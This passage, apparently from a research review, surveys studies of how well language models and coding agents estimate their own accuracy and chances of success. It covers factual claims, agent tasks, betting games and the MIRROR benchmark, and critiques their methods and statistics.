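But runs of right or wrong answers would also appear if some topics were simply harder than others. Suppose a model gets 70% of facts right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer affects the next. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy is 45%. After three wrong answers in a row, the topic is probably obscure, so the chance of a right answer next falls to 23%. After four right answers in a row, it rises to 70%. SLAQ mixes popular and obscure topics by design, so its runs are weak evidence that one mistake causes another.

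Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also switched off parts of four small Qwen models in turn to find which mattered most for producing an answer. The important parts overlapped more when a model got a fact right in both the short and long answers than when it got it right in only one (0.316 against 0.272, where 1 is complete overlap). Measures of this kind predicted whether the two answers would match with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The small models may therefore use partly different parts of the network to recall the same fact in short and long answers. However, some of the difference could arise because a mismatched pair contains one right and one wrong answer, which use different words.

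### Confidence in the whole answer

Even if a model's confidence in each claim were perfectly calibrated, this would not determine how confident it should be in the whole answer. Suppose a short biography contains five claims and the model is 80% confident in each. If it is well calibrated, it should expect four of the five to be right. The chance that all five are right depends on how the errors fall:

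| How errors fall | Average number right | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4 | 33% |
| All five right or all five wrong | 4 | 80% |
| Exactly one wrong in every biography | 4 | 0% |

The 33% is $0.8^5$, which assumes that errors are independent. Errors would occur together if the model had confused two people with the same name, but would be closer to independent if it had misremembered a birthplace and, for unrelated reasons, the date of a prize. SLAQ's runs suggest that real errors cluster, whether because some topics are hard or because one error leads to another. If so, multiplying the confidences would often underestimate the chance that the whole answer is correct. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as a problem for future work.

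A good score for whole answers can also hide poorly calibrated confidence in individual claims. One way to score a whole answer is to compare the model's average confidence with the share of claims that are right. Suppose a biography has ten claims, five of them right, and the model gives 10% confidence to each right claim and 90% to each wrong one. Its average confidence is 50%, which matches its accuracy, but a reader who trusted only the high-confidence claims would believe all five wrong ones and none of the right ones.

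*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports a milder form of the same problem in real models. The study split long answers from seven open models into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. One of its measures of confidence in a claim was the share of further answers to the same prompt that supported it. With this measure, Llama 3 8B's biographies had an ECE of 0.056 for whole answers and 0.100 for individual claims. Calibration was worse for claims than for whole answers across almost all the models, datasets and confidence measures, as expected when averaging cancels out errors in opposite directions.

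In the study, models also rated their confidence in each claim from 0 to 10. On biographies, larger models were much better at this. ECE fell from 0.268 for Llama 3 8B to 0.106 for the 70-billion-parameter version, while ECE for the measure based on repeated answers was 0.100 for both. When models judged their claims directly, their confidence fell towards the end of an answer. Accuracy in SLAQ also fell, but on different questions, so it's not clear whether confidence fell by the right amount.

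### Newer models

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared ways of finding false claims in long answers by Gemini 2.5, GPT-4o and Llama 4 models. The best methods generated ten more answers to the same prompt and measured how well those answers supported each claim. The top method had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and subject. Few methods had an ECE below 0.1.

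One of the other methods comes close to testing whether confidence in a short answer predicts accuracy in a long one. It turned each claim from the long answer into a separate question, asked the model that question several times and measured how well the answers agreed. Its best AUROC for each model and subject ranged from only 0.555 to 0.654, so consistency on a fact asked alone only weakly predicted whether the long answer got that fact right.

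The questions partly explain the weak link, though. Bouchard and colleagues use the example of a claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. If the question asks for her profession, several answers are correct, including "comedian", so a model can be inconsistent without being wrong. But a question about whether she was an actor reveals the expected answer. A test with well-matched questions, like UNCLE's, might show a stronger link.

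Imperfect confidence scores can still be useful. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies that had the lowest confidence, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. The average confidence across an answer's claims was usually the best predictor of what share of them was right. The lowest confidence was a notably worse predictor, so one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the rest.

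Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested the confidence that two more recent models state in words. On 99 trivia questions, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash. DeepSeek also wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Its AUROC for these claims was 0.884.

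There is very little evidence for the apparent small drop from short answers to long ones. Only five of the 88 claims that Meyer and colleagues could check were false, so each false claim accounts for a fifth of the AUROC. DeepSeek gave those five an average confidence of 83%, not far below the 92% it gave to true claims. Unlike the models in UNCLE, DeepSeek also chose which facts to include, so it could have left out the ones it was least sure of.

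Stated confidence has done worse in larger tests of long answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 open models. Each response worked through a problem to one final answer, so the test covers confidence in a conclusion, not in separate facts. In models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy, although some reasoning models did a little better. The share of a model's ten attempts that reached the same final answer was well calibrated.

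Meyer and colleagues found the reverse on trivia, where agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of only 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, well below that of stated confidence. The models and the number of attempts differed, but so did the kind of mistake. A slip in a long calculation may well not recur, whereas a model that has learned something false about a boxer tends to repeat it. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine trivia errors in all three further answers.

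## Predicting success at coding and agent tasks

To repair a program, a model may have to read files, run tests and undo mistakes. Researchers call a model an agent when it works this way, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on how well models predict their own success at programming.

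### Forecasts before writing any code

The first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python tasks. The model received a prompt with a task and instructions to estimate its chance of success in a single attempt, without solving the task. The prompt included a warning that failing later would be a very serious mistake. In a separate conversation, the model wrote the code, which was graded using the benchmark's tests.

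Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, but most had an AUROC above 0.5. Newer Claude models did better than older ones: as general capability increased, overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to rise. Barkan and colleagues found neither trend among the Llama and GPT models. The older Claude models had a low AUROC, though, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

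For these forecasts, Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning, the hidden working that many models do before they reply. With reasoning on, a model could write the whole program before replying and then report its confidence in the finished answer instead of making a forecast. But the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning switched on.

### Choosing which work to accept

In the second experiment, the model played a contractor and received nine offers in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted task earned $1 if the code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. Earlier offers and results stayed in the conversation so that the model could learn from them, but it never found out whether it would have solved a task it declined.

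Barkan and colleagues arranged for half of the offers to be solvable. They drew the tasks from two pools, 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all the models had failed, with some substitutions for two models released later. Nine offers that are each solvable or unsolvable can come in 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and each model faced all 512. If $a_s$ is the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and $a_u$ the share of unsolvable ones, its average profit per offer in dollars is

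$$\text{Profit} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_s - a_u)$$

A model that accepts everything breaks even, and so does one that declines everything. Perfect foresight earns 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1's average forecast barely changed over the nine offers despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting about half of the tasks by the fifth offer. Its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer, mainly because they accepted fewer tasks. But every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, despite the failures in its context.

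A model can make rational decisions based on its forecasts and still lose money because the forecasts are wrong. If its chance of success is $p$, accepting a task earns it $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ dollars on average. A model that puts its chance at 80% should accept, because its expected gain is 60 cents. If its true chance is 40%, it will lose an average of 20 cents per task.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions followed from their forecasts. Each model accepted nearly all tasks above some level of stated confidence and declined nearly all below it. The models were also risk-averse, meaning they required better than even odds. For example, a model that starts with nothing and accepts only tasks where its stated confidence is above 70% treats a lost dollar as 2.3 times as important as a gained one (0.7 ÷ 0.3).

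A threshold like this explains how a small drop in confidence can raise profits so much. Suppose a model predicts an 85% chance of success on every solvable task and 75% on every unsolvable one, and accepts tasks above 70%. It accepts every task and breaks even. If experience lowers all its forecasts by 10 points, it predicts 75% and 65%, declines every unsolvable task and earns the maximum. Its AUROC is 1.0 before and after, and it is still overconfident by 20 points.

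Barkan and colleagues take the match between forecasts and decisions as evidence that models honestly report the confidence that guides their choices. However, the prompt required models to reply on one line, with the percentage first and the decision second. A model could have stated a number that barely reflected its confidence and then chosen the decision that fitted it.

The experiment is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the solvable tasks were ones that all the original models could solve, and the unsolvable tasks were ones that none could. A model could get the maximum score by estimating what is hard for language models in general, without any information about its own particular strengths.

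### Confidence during the work

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of them. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

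For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, which at first helped to separate successes from failures, but their confidence on tasks they would fail slowly caught up.

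Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures as they worked. Final estimates were significantly better than first ones for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. This experiment also included four reasoning models with reasoning on, because no agent could finish a task in its hidden reasoning before the first tool call. These four models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

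Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for estimates before, during and after work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These tasks are harder and require changes to about four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made the estimates. Before the work, it could read the project's code but not run it. Afterwards, it saw the proposed changes, and in one version of the test the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

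| | Tasks solved | Average estimate: before / after / after a bug hunt | AUROC: before / after / after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 73% / 61% | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 77% / 62% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 61% / 47% | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |

All nine averages are far too high. Gemini's estimates before starting work were so close to 100% that they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

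For all three models, AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it, even though the second agent had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts from the difficulty of the problem. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success for a change to a web browser's dark mode, because the change depended on the exact name of a setting it couldn't look up. After seeing a neat solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. However, the AUROC differences are small for a sample of 100 tasks. The 95% interval for Claude was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

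Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident, but it did not always make them better at telling working solutions from faulty ones. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on working solutions and 12 points on faulty ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have about the same effect. Claude lowered its estimates by 8 points on working solutions and 16 points on faulty ones, which suggests that it detected some faults, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

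Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It was no longer overconfident by then, as its true success rate was 27%. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, because it had lost confidence about equally in attempts that would succeed and attempts that would fail.

This is the opposite of the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet models. Apart from using different models, the experiments collected estimates in different ways. In Barkan's, the agent doing the task rated itself, while Kaddour's second agent read another agent's unfinished work and was told to consider signs of confusion. How confidence changes during a task may therefore depend heavily on who gives the estimate and what the prompt asks for.

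How well an agent's confidence predicts success also depends on the kind of task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models as research agents, mostly on questions that require long web searches. The agents' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well at the end (average AUROC 0.85), but much less well halfway through (at most 0.60). The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts about the first had little to do with the final answer. At the end, the agent has a short answer and the evidence for it, so judging its work is more like judging an answer to a trivia question than reviewing four altered files. That may be why the research agents' final confidence was so much more informative than the coding agents'.

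### Newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared one large open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model saw only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times. Suvarna and colleagues averaged these estimates, then ran 32 attempts at each task to measure how often the model succeeded.

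| | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The models forecast lower success on the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 points lower there than on the other benchmark, and its average forecast was about 22 points lower. Each of the three models overestimated its success by nearly the same amount on both benchmarks.

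Forecasts for single tasks were less reliable. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each gave itself an 88% chance of solving a task involving a web connection, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, the forecasts were roughly right about which model would struggle. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 gave itself 96% and succeeded 29 times.

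GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score on TBLite, 0.21, compared with 0.30 and 0.40 for the small models. But predicting a 73% chance of success for every task, GLM-5.2's average success rate, would have scored 0.20 without distinguishing any task from another. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, so their results are stronger evidence about overconfidence than about discrimination.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of simulated household tasks, covers the most recent models with stated probabilities. These include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all with reasoning set to high. Before each of 100 tasks, each model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave the probability that this prediction was exactly right. Confidence separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for Sol, 0.80 for Sonnet and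 0.72 for Gemini. GPT-6 Luna had the highest AUROC of the eight models, at 0.87.

These scores are well above those of Kaddour's coding agents, but the tasks probably account for some of the difference. The tasks range from waving a hand to completing several goals in a set order, so the instruction gives a good idea of the difficulty. The models were still generally overconfident. They were more accurate when reviewing their work than when forecasting, but even then they overestimated how much they had finished.

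Recent coding agents also have trouble recognising their own failures. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), agents worked through chains of 20 requests on a software project and submitted each piece of work when they believed it was complete. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best of ten models, failed to meet 16% of the requests. When Cuadron and Gupta asked five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time on average. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't measure calibration, but a model with such low accuracy has little basis for a good probability estimate.

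Models' forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly overestimated how long their work would take.

### Hard tasks and failed attempts

A model's forecasts can be good because they identify hard tasks or because they identify particular attempts that are going wrong. A programmer can use the first kind of forecast to decide which tasks to give the model and the second to decide when to stop an attempt.

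A forecaster can judge task difficulty well without any access to the agent. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that used only fixed properties of each SWE-bench Verified task and reached an AUROC of 0.841 before the agent had done anything. A model that matched this score when forecasting its own success might only be good at judging how hard software problems are.

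In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its chance of finishing a text-based household task, and rewarded it according to how the attempt turned out. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail. To control for difficulty, Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agent was much less able to tell which of these attempts would succeed.

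Another problem with estimates made during the work is that the number of steps taken can reveal the outcome, since agents that fail often keep going for longer. On recorded attempts at the household tasks, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.681 for the trained model's stated confidence. Hathidara found that the trained model's confidence still carried some information after he removed the effect of these two cues, while the untrained model's carried almost none.

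### Rating effort and ability instead

There may be better ways to find out what a model can tell about its performance than asking it for a probability. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) borrowed other questions from human psychology and put them to 12 models on 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics, science and factual recall. After answering, each model rated its confidence, effort, ability, understanding and three emotional qualities, such as pleasantness, from 1 to 10. The researchers treated a high effort rating as a prediction of failure.

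Ratings of effort and ability often predicted success better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by 6.7 AUROC points for the commercial models and 8.9 for the open ones. On the standard tasks, the gains were 10.1 and 8.4 points. These averages somewhat overstate the advantage, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked the best of seven ratings for each model after seeing the results. But when they combined ratings with confidence, effort also added the most information, and the emotional ratings added almost nothing.

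Effort ratings were also less overoptimistic. To measure this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted each rating into an estimated chance of success, although they had not asked the models for one. If a model tends to give middling effort ratings regardless of the task, the converted figures will look suitably cautious on hard tasks. The AUROC results avoid this problem because they need no conversion.

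There is some evidence that effort ratings reflect more than question difficulty. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, as expected if the tasks are easier for them. The ratings also remained useful after Bhattacharyya and colleagues accounted for difficulty ratings from an outside source.

Most of these ratings came after the answer, so they could not help a model decide whether to try. In a separate test on the harder tasks, models considered their confidence, effort or ability first and could then decline to answer:

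| Accuracy on the questions answered | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to decline | 28.2% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 26.6% |
| Could decline, no reflection | 32.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 27.4% |
| Considered confidence first | 35.2% | 45.7% | 45.6% | 27.8% |
| Considered effort first | 39.4% | 46.9% | 45.7% | 27.0% |

Thinking about effort helped Claude most and made almost no difference to GPT-5.2 mini. Llama did slightly worse with it than with no reflection. Gemini 3 Flash rarely made good use of the option to decline, even though its ratings before answering helped predict its errors. A model can therefore assess itself informatively without acting on the assessment, unlike the contractors in Barkan's experiment.

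The self-rating that best predicted success also depended on the task. Effort was most often the best predictor on reasoning problems, while confidence and ability did better on factual recall. This makes sense if a model either retrieves a fact or doesn't, with little extra work involved. The rating that works best for obscure facts may therefore not work best for coding and agent tasks.

None of the coding, terminal or household studies measured calibration on facts in the same models. Barkan and colleagues note only that their AUROC scores resemble those from another team's tests on trivia and drawings. A proper comparison needs both kinds of self-assessment from each model, which the MIRROR benchmark was built to collect. *Beyond Confidence* partly meets this need, because the same 12 models rated all of its harder tasks, which include AA-Omniscience questions, mathematics and coding.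 It found that success on recall tasks was easier to predict than success on tasks with several steps of reasoning. But it doesn't report whether the models that judged their factual answers best also judged their other work best, and its tasks call for a single response rather than hours of work by an agent.

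## Several kinds of self-assessment in the same models

A few recent studies have collected several kinds of self-assessment from the same models, with very different degrees of care.

### Estimating a score before and after a game

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with up to four chatbots on five tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, naming hand-drawn sketches, and answering two sets of trivia questions. The people and chatbots gave a confidence for every answer and estimated their total score at the end. In the sketch and trivia tasks, they also forecast their total after a short practice round. They never learned which answers in the main round were right, so any later correction to their estimates had to come from the experience of answering.

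One trivia set covered popular culture, with questions such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The other covered course ratings, grades and shop prices at an unnamed university, using data that weren't online. Every question had two options, so guessing would get half of them right.

In the table, the average miss is the distance between a player's estimate and actual score, in either direction.

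| Game and player | Forecast | Actual score | Estimate afterwards | Average miss: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (20)** | | | | |
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 3.0 / 2.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 1.5 / 3.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.1 / 13.5 |
| **Popular culture (22)** | | | | |
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.5 / 3.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 3.4 / 3.4 |
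| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 / 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 2.2 / 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.5 / 2.1 |
| **University (30)** | | | | |
| People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 / 4.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 6.4 / 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 1.6 / 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 / 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 4.0 / 3.6 |

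People's estimates clearly improved afterwards in the sketch game, but their improvement on the university questions could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On popular culture they didn't improve at all, and their final estimate was lower than the 11 they could expect from guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved in both trivia games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one. These results don't quite support Bittel's statement in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news story about the study, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

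But the chatbots got worse in six of their ten before-and-after comparisons, improved in three and barely changed in one. In the most extreme case, Gemini named fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. The Claude Sonnet coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested also grew more overconfident as they worked.

In the football and Oscar games, Cash and colleagues asked people and models to estimate their scores only after they had made their predictions. People got 61% of the football results right and expected 59%. ChatGPT-3.5 got 66% and expected 67%, while Bard (later renamed Gemini) got 57% and expected 66%. Of the nine Oscar winners, people named 3.7 and expected 4.3, ChatGPT named 5.2 and expected 5.8, and Gemini named 6.1 and expected 6.1.

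The confidence that players gave for each answer shows how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones:

| AUROC | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football results | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscar winners | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Popular culture | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
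| University | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Judging single answers and estimating a total were separate skills. Gemini estimated its Oscar total perfectly on average, but its confidence was little better than chance at picking out which predictions would come true. In the sketch game, a later version of Gemini overestimated its total by 13 sketches, yet its AUROC was 0.74. (That figure rests on only 28 right guesses out of 600.)

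The chatbots also ranked differently in the two trivia games. Claude Sonnet had the highest AUROC of the four on popular culture and the lowest on the university questions. Cash and colleagues used newer versions of Sonnet and Gemini in the second game, which may explain part of the change. Four chatbots are too few for a useful correlation.

### The levels and channels of MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, on four levels of self-knowledge. Level 0 is knowing the chance of answering a single question correctly. Level 1 is applying that knowledge to tasks that need the same skill without naming it. Level 2 is predicting success on tasks that combine two domains, and level 3 is acting on self-knowledge. The 5,000 single questions cover eight domains, of which only one consists of facts and the others include arithmetic, spatial reasoning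 and social situations.

Each model faced the same questions through five channels, in separate conversations:

| Channel | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Betting | Answers and stakes 1 to 10 points, which it wins if right and loses if wrong |
| Opting out | Answers for +3 points if right and −1 if wrong, or skips for a certain +1 |
| Choosing difficulty | Picks a hard question (+5 or −3) or an easy one (+1 or 0) |
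| Using tools | Answers alone or calls on a calculator, a search engine, an expert or a reviewer |
| Free text | Answers normally, and Wang counts the hedges and caveats |

If a model had one underlying sense of which questions it would get wrong, the channels should agree, and it should skip and hedge more on questions where it bets less. For each of eight models, Wang measured this agreement as the average rank correlation between channels. It ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1, and was below 0.2 for seven of the eight. So a model's confidence on a question depended heavily on how Wang asked for it, even when the kind of task stayed the same.

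Some of the disagreement may come from how the channels were scored. A model that stakes $w$ points with a chance $p$ of being right wins $w(2p-1)$ points on average. To win the most points, it should stake the full 10 whenever its chance is above 50% and only 1 otherwise. Wang calculated ECE from the bets by treating a stake of 10 as 100% confidence, so a model that bet this way with a 60% chance of being right would look overconfident by 40 percentage points. Wang acknowledges that the betting rule doesn't reward honest probabilities.

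For level 1, Wang compared each model's accuracy in a domain with its confidence on tasks that required that domain without naming it. The mean absolute correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.18 across the 11 models tested, so a model's weakness in a domain had little bearing on its confidence in those tasks.

### Predicting success on two domains at once

The level 2 tasks each combine two domains, such as arithmetic and factual knowledge. The model rates its chance of success from 0 to 100. Wang's compositional calibration error (CCE) then measures how much worse this estimate is than the model's estimate for a single domain:

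$$\text{CCE} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Bigl(\bigl|\hat{p}_{ab}(t) - \text{Acc}_{ab}(t)\bigr| - \bigl|\hat{p}_{a}(t) - \text{Acc}_{a}(t)\bigr|\Bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the set of tasks, $\hat{p}_{ab}$ and $\text{Acc}_{ab}$ are the predicted and actual accuracy on the combined task, and $\hat{p}_a$ and $\text{Acc}_a$ are the same for the main domain alone. Suppose a model predicts 80% accuracy on a combined task and gets 30%, and predicts 75% in the main domain and gets 65%. Its errors are 50 and 10 points, so the task adds the difference, 0.40, to the sum.

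CCE ranged from 0.500 to 0.943 across 15 models on a first set of about 25 tasks, and from 0.434 to 0.758 on a larger set of 112. On the larger set, every model's mean confidence was above 0.73 and its accuracy was below 0.54, so every model was overconfident by at least 19 points.

CCE makes the problem look bigger than that, possibly because it measures the error on each task separately. Wang ran the models at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, so a model's accuracy on one task is probably either 0 or 1. A model that gives 50% confidence every time and gets half the tasks right is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is 50 points off on each task. Subtracting the single-domain error cancels this only if that error is inflated in the same way. Comparing mean confidence with mean accuracy gives safer evidence, and it shows clear overconfidence.

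### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

For level 3, Wang wrote 597 tasks with two parts, each needing a different domain. The model could do each part itself, use a tool or hand it over. Wang called a domain weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model did alone and got wrong.

| Condition | Mean confident failure rate |
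|---|---|
| The model gets no information about itself | 0.600 |
| The model sees its own scores by domain | 0.605 |
| The model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside rule uses the scores to decide what the model may do alone | 0.143 |

Showing the models their own scores did not change their failure rate. The contractors in Barkan's experiment did act on their confidence, but they had stated it themselves just before deciding. Wang's models received a profile of their strengths and weaknesses and had to work out when it applied.

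The large drop under the outside rule is less informative, because the rule takes weak domains away from the model and the failure rate counts only failures in those domains. When Wang applied the rule to recorded answers, the rate fell to exactly zero. The rule also creates work for someone else, since the models handled an average of 90% of the parts alone without it and 46% with it. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary.

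Overall success is a fairer measure, and it depends on how well the people and tools that take over do the work. In one set of tests, they got 50.2% of it right. At that rate, the rule would raise overall success from 37% to 47%. If they got 80% right, overall success would reach 62%.

### Correlations across the MIRROR models

Wang published scores for each model at several levels, which makes it possible to ask whether models that do well at one do well at another. The nearest thing to a level 0 score for each model is the "MIRROR gap". The correlations below are a new calculation from the published scores and don't appear in Wang's paper:

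| MIRROR gap compared with | Models | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional error, about 25 tasks | 15 | 0.07 | −0.46 to 0.56 |
| Compositional error, 112 tasks | 12 | −0.46 | −0.82 to 0.16 |
| Confident failures, no information given | 16 | 0.18 | −0.35 to 0.62 |

There are so few models that each interval includes both zero and correlations strong enough to matter. Removing a single model can also change the result. Without DeepSeek-V3, the correlation with confident failures drops from 0.18 to −0.12.

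The bigger problem is that the gap doesn't measure calibration. Wang defines it as the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers in free text, ignoring sign and averaged over the eight domains:

$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{d=1}^{8}\bigl|\text{Acc}_{\text{bet}}(d) - \text{Acc}_{\text{free}}(d)\bigr|$$

This formula doesn't include confidence. A model that gets 50% right in free text and 65% right when betting has a gap of 0.15, whether it bets wisely or at random. A positive gap means the model answered more questions correctly when betting than in free text, which isn't overconfidence, though Wang interprets it that way. Each model's ECE would be a better basis for the comparison, even with the problem of the bets, but Wang gives only the range across models, 0.083 to 0.526.

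The compositional errors are also unstable. The 12 models with published scores on both sets of tasks rank very differently on the two, with a correlation of only 0.10. If that were the true correlation between repeats of the same measure, the measure's expected correlation with anything else would be at most about √0.10, or 0.32. The errors would then probably correlate weakly with the gap even if the underlying abilities were closely related.

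The paper's text and its table of results also disagree. The text gives a mean confident failure rate of 0.600 and a maximum of 0.937, but the rates in the table average 0.655 and include 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3. The text describes 16 models on the larger set of combined tasks, but the paper lists scores for 12.

Wang ran a similar test comparing gaps and failures in narrower subjects. After accounting for accuracy, the gap didn't predict confident failures (partial correlation −0.044, p = 0.557). Wang concludes that better self-knowledge isn't the remedy for these failures. But this test uses the same gap, so it can't show whether well-calibrated models fail less often.

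### Withdrawing an answer and asking for help

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) compared decisions that 20 models made before and after answering questions. On five tests, the model answered each question and then chose to keep or withdraw its answer. Its score was how much higher its withdrawal rate was for wrong answers than for right ones. On a sixth test, the model chose beforehand whether to answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter.

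The withdrawal score correlated at 0.17 (interval −0.29 to 0.57) with the share of questions a model answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best withdrawal score, 39 points, but answered 98.6% of the sixth test's questions directly. Cacioli takes cases like this as the main evidence that models can judge finished answers without regulating what they attempt.

However, answering directly was probably the right choice for Sonnet. A model can earn at most half credit with a hint, so one with a better than 50% chance of being right scores higher on average by answering directly. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit on that test. The share of direct answers measures how readily a model attempts questions, and a model with perfect self-assessment could still answer nearly all of them directly.

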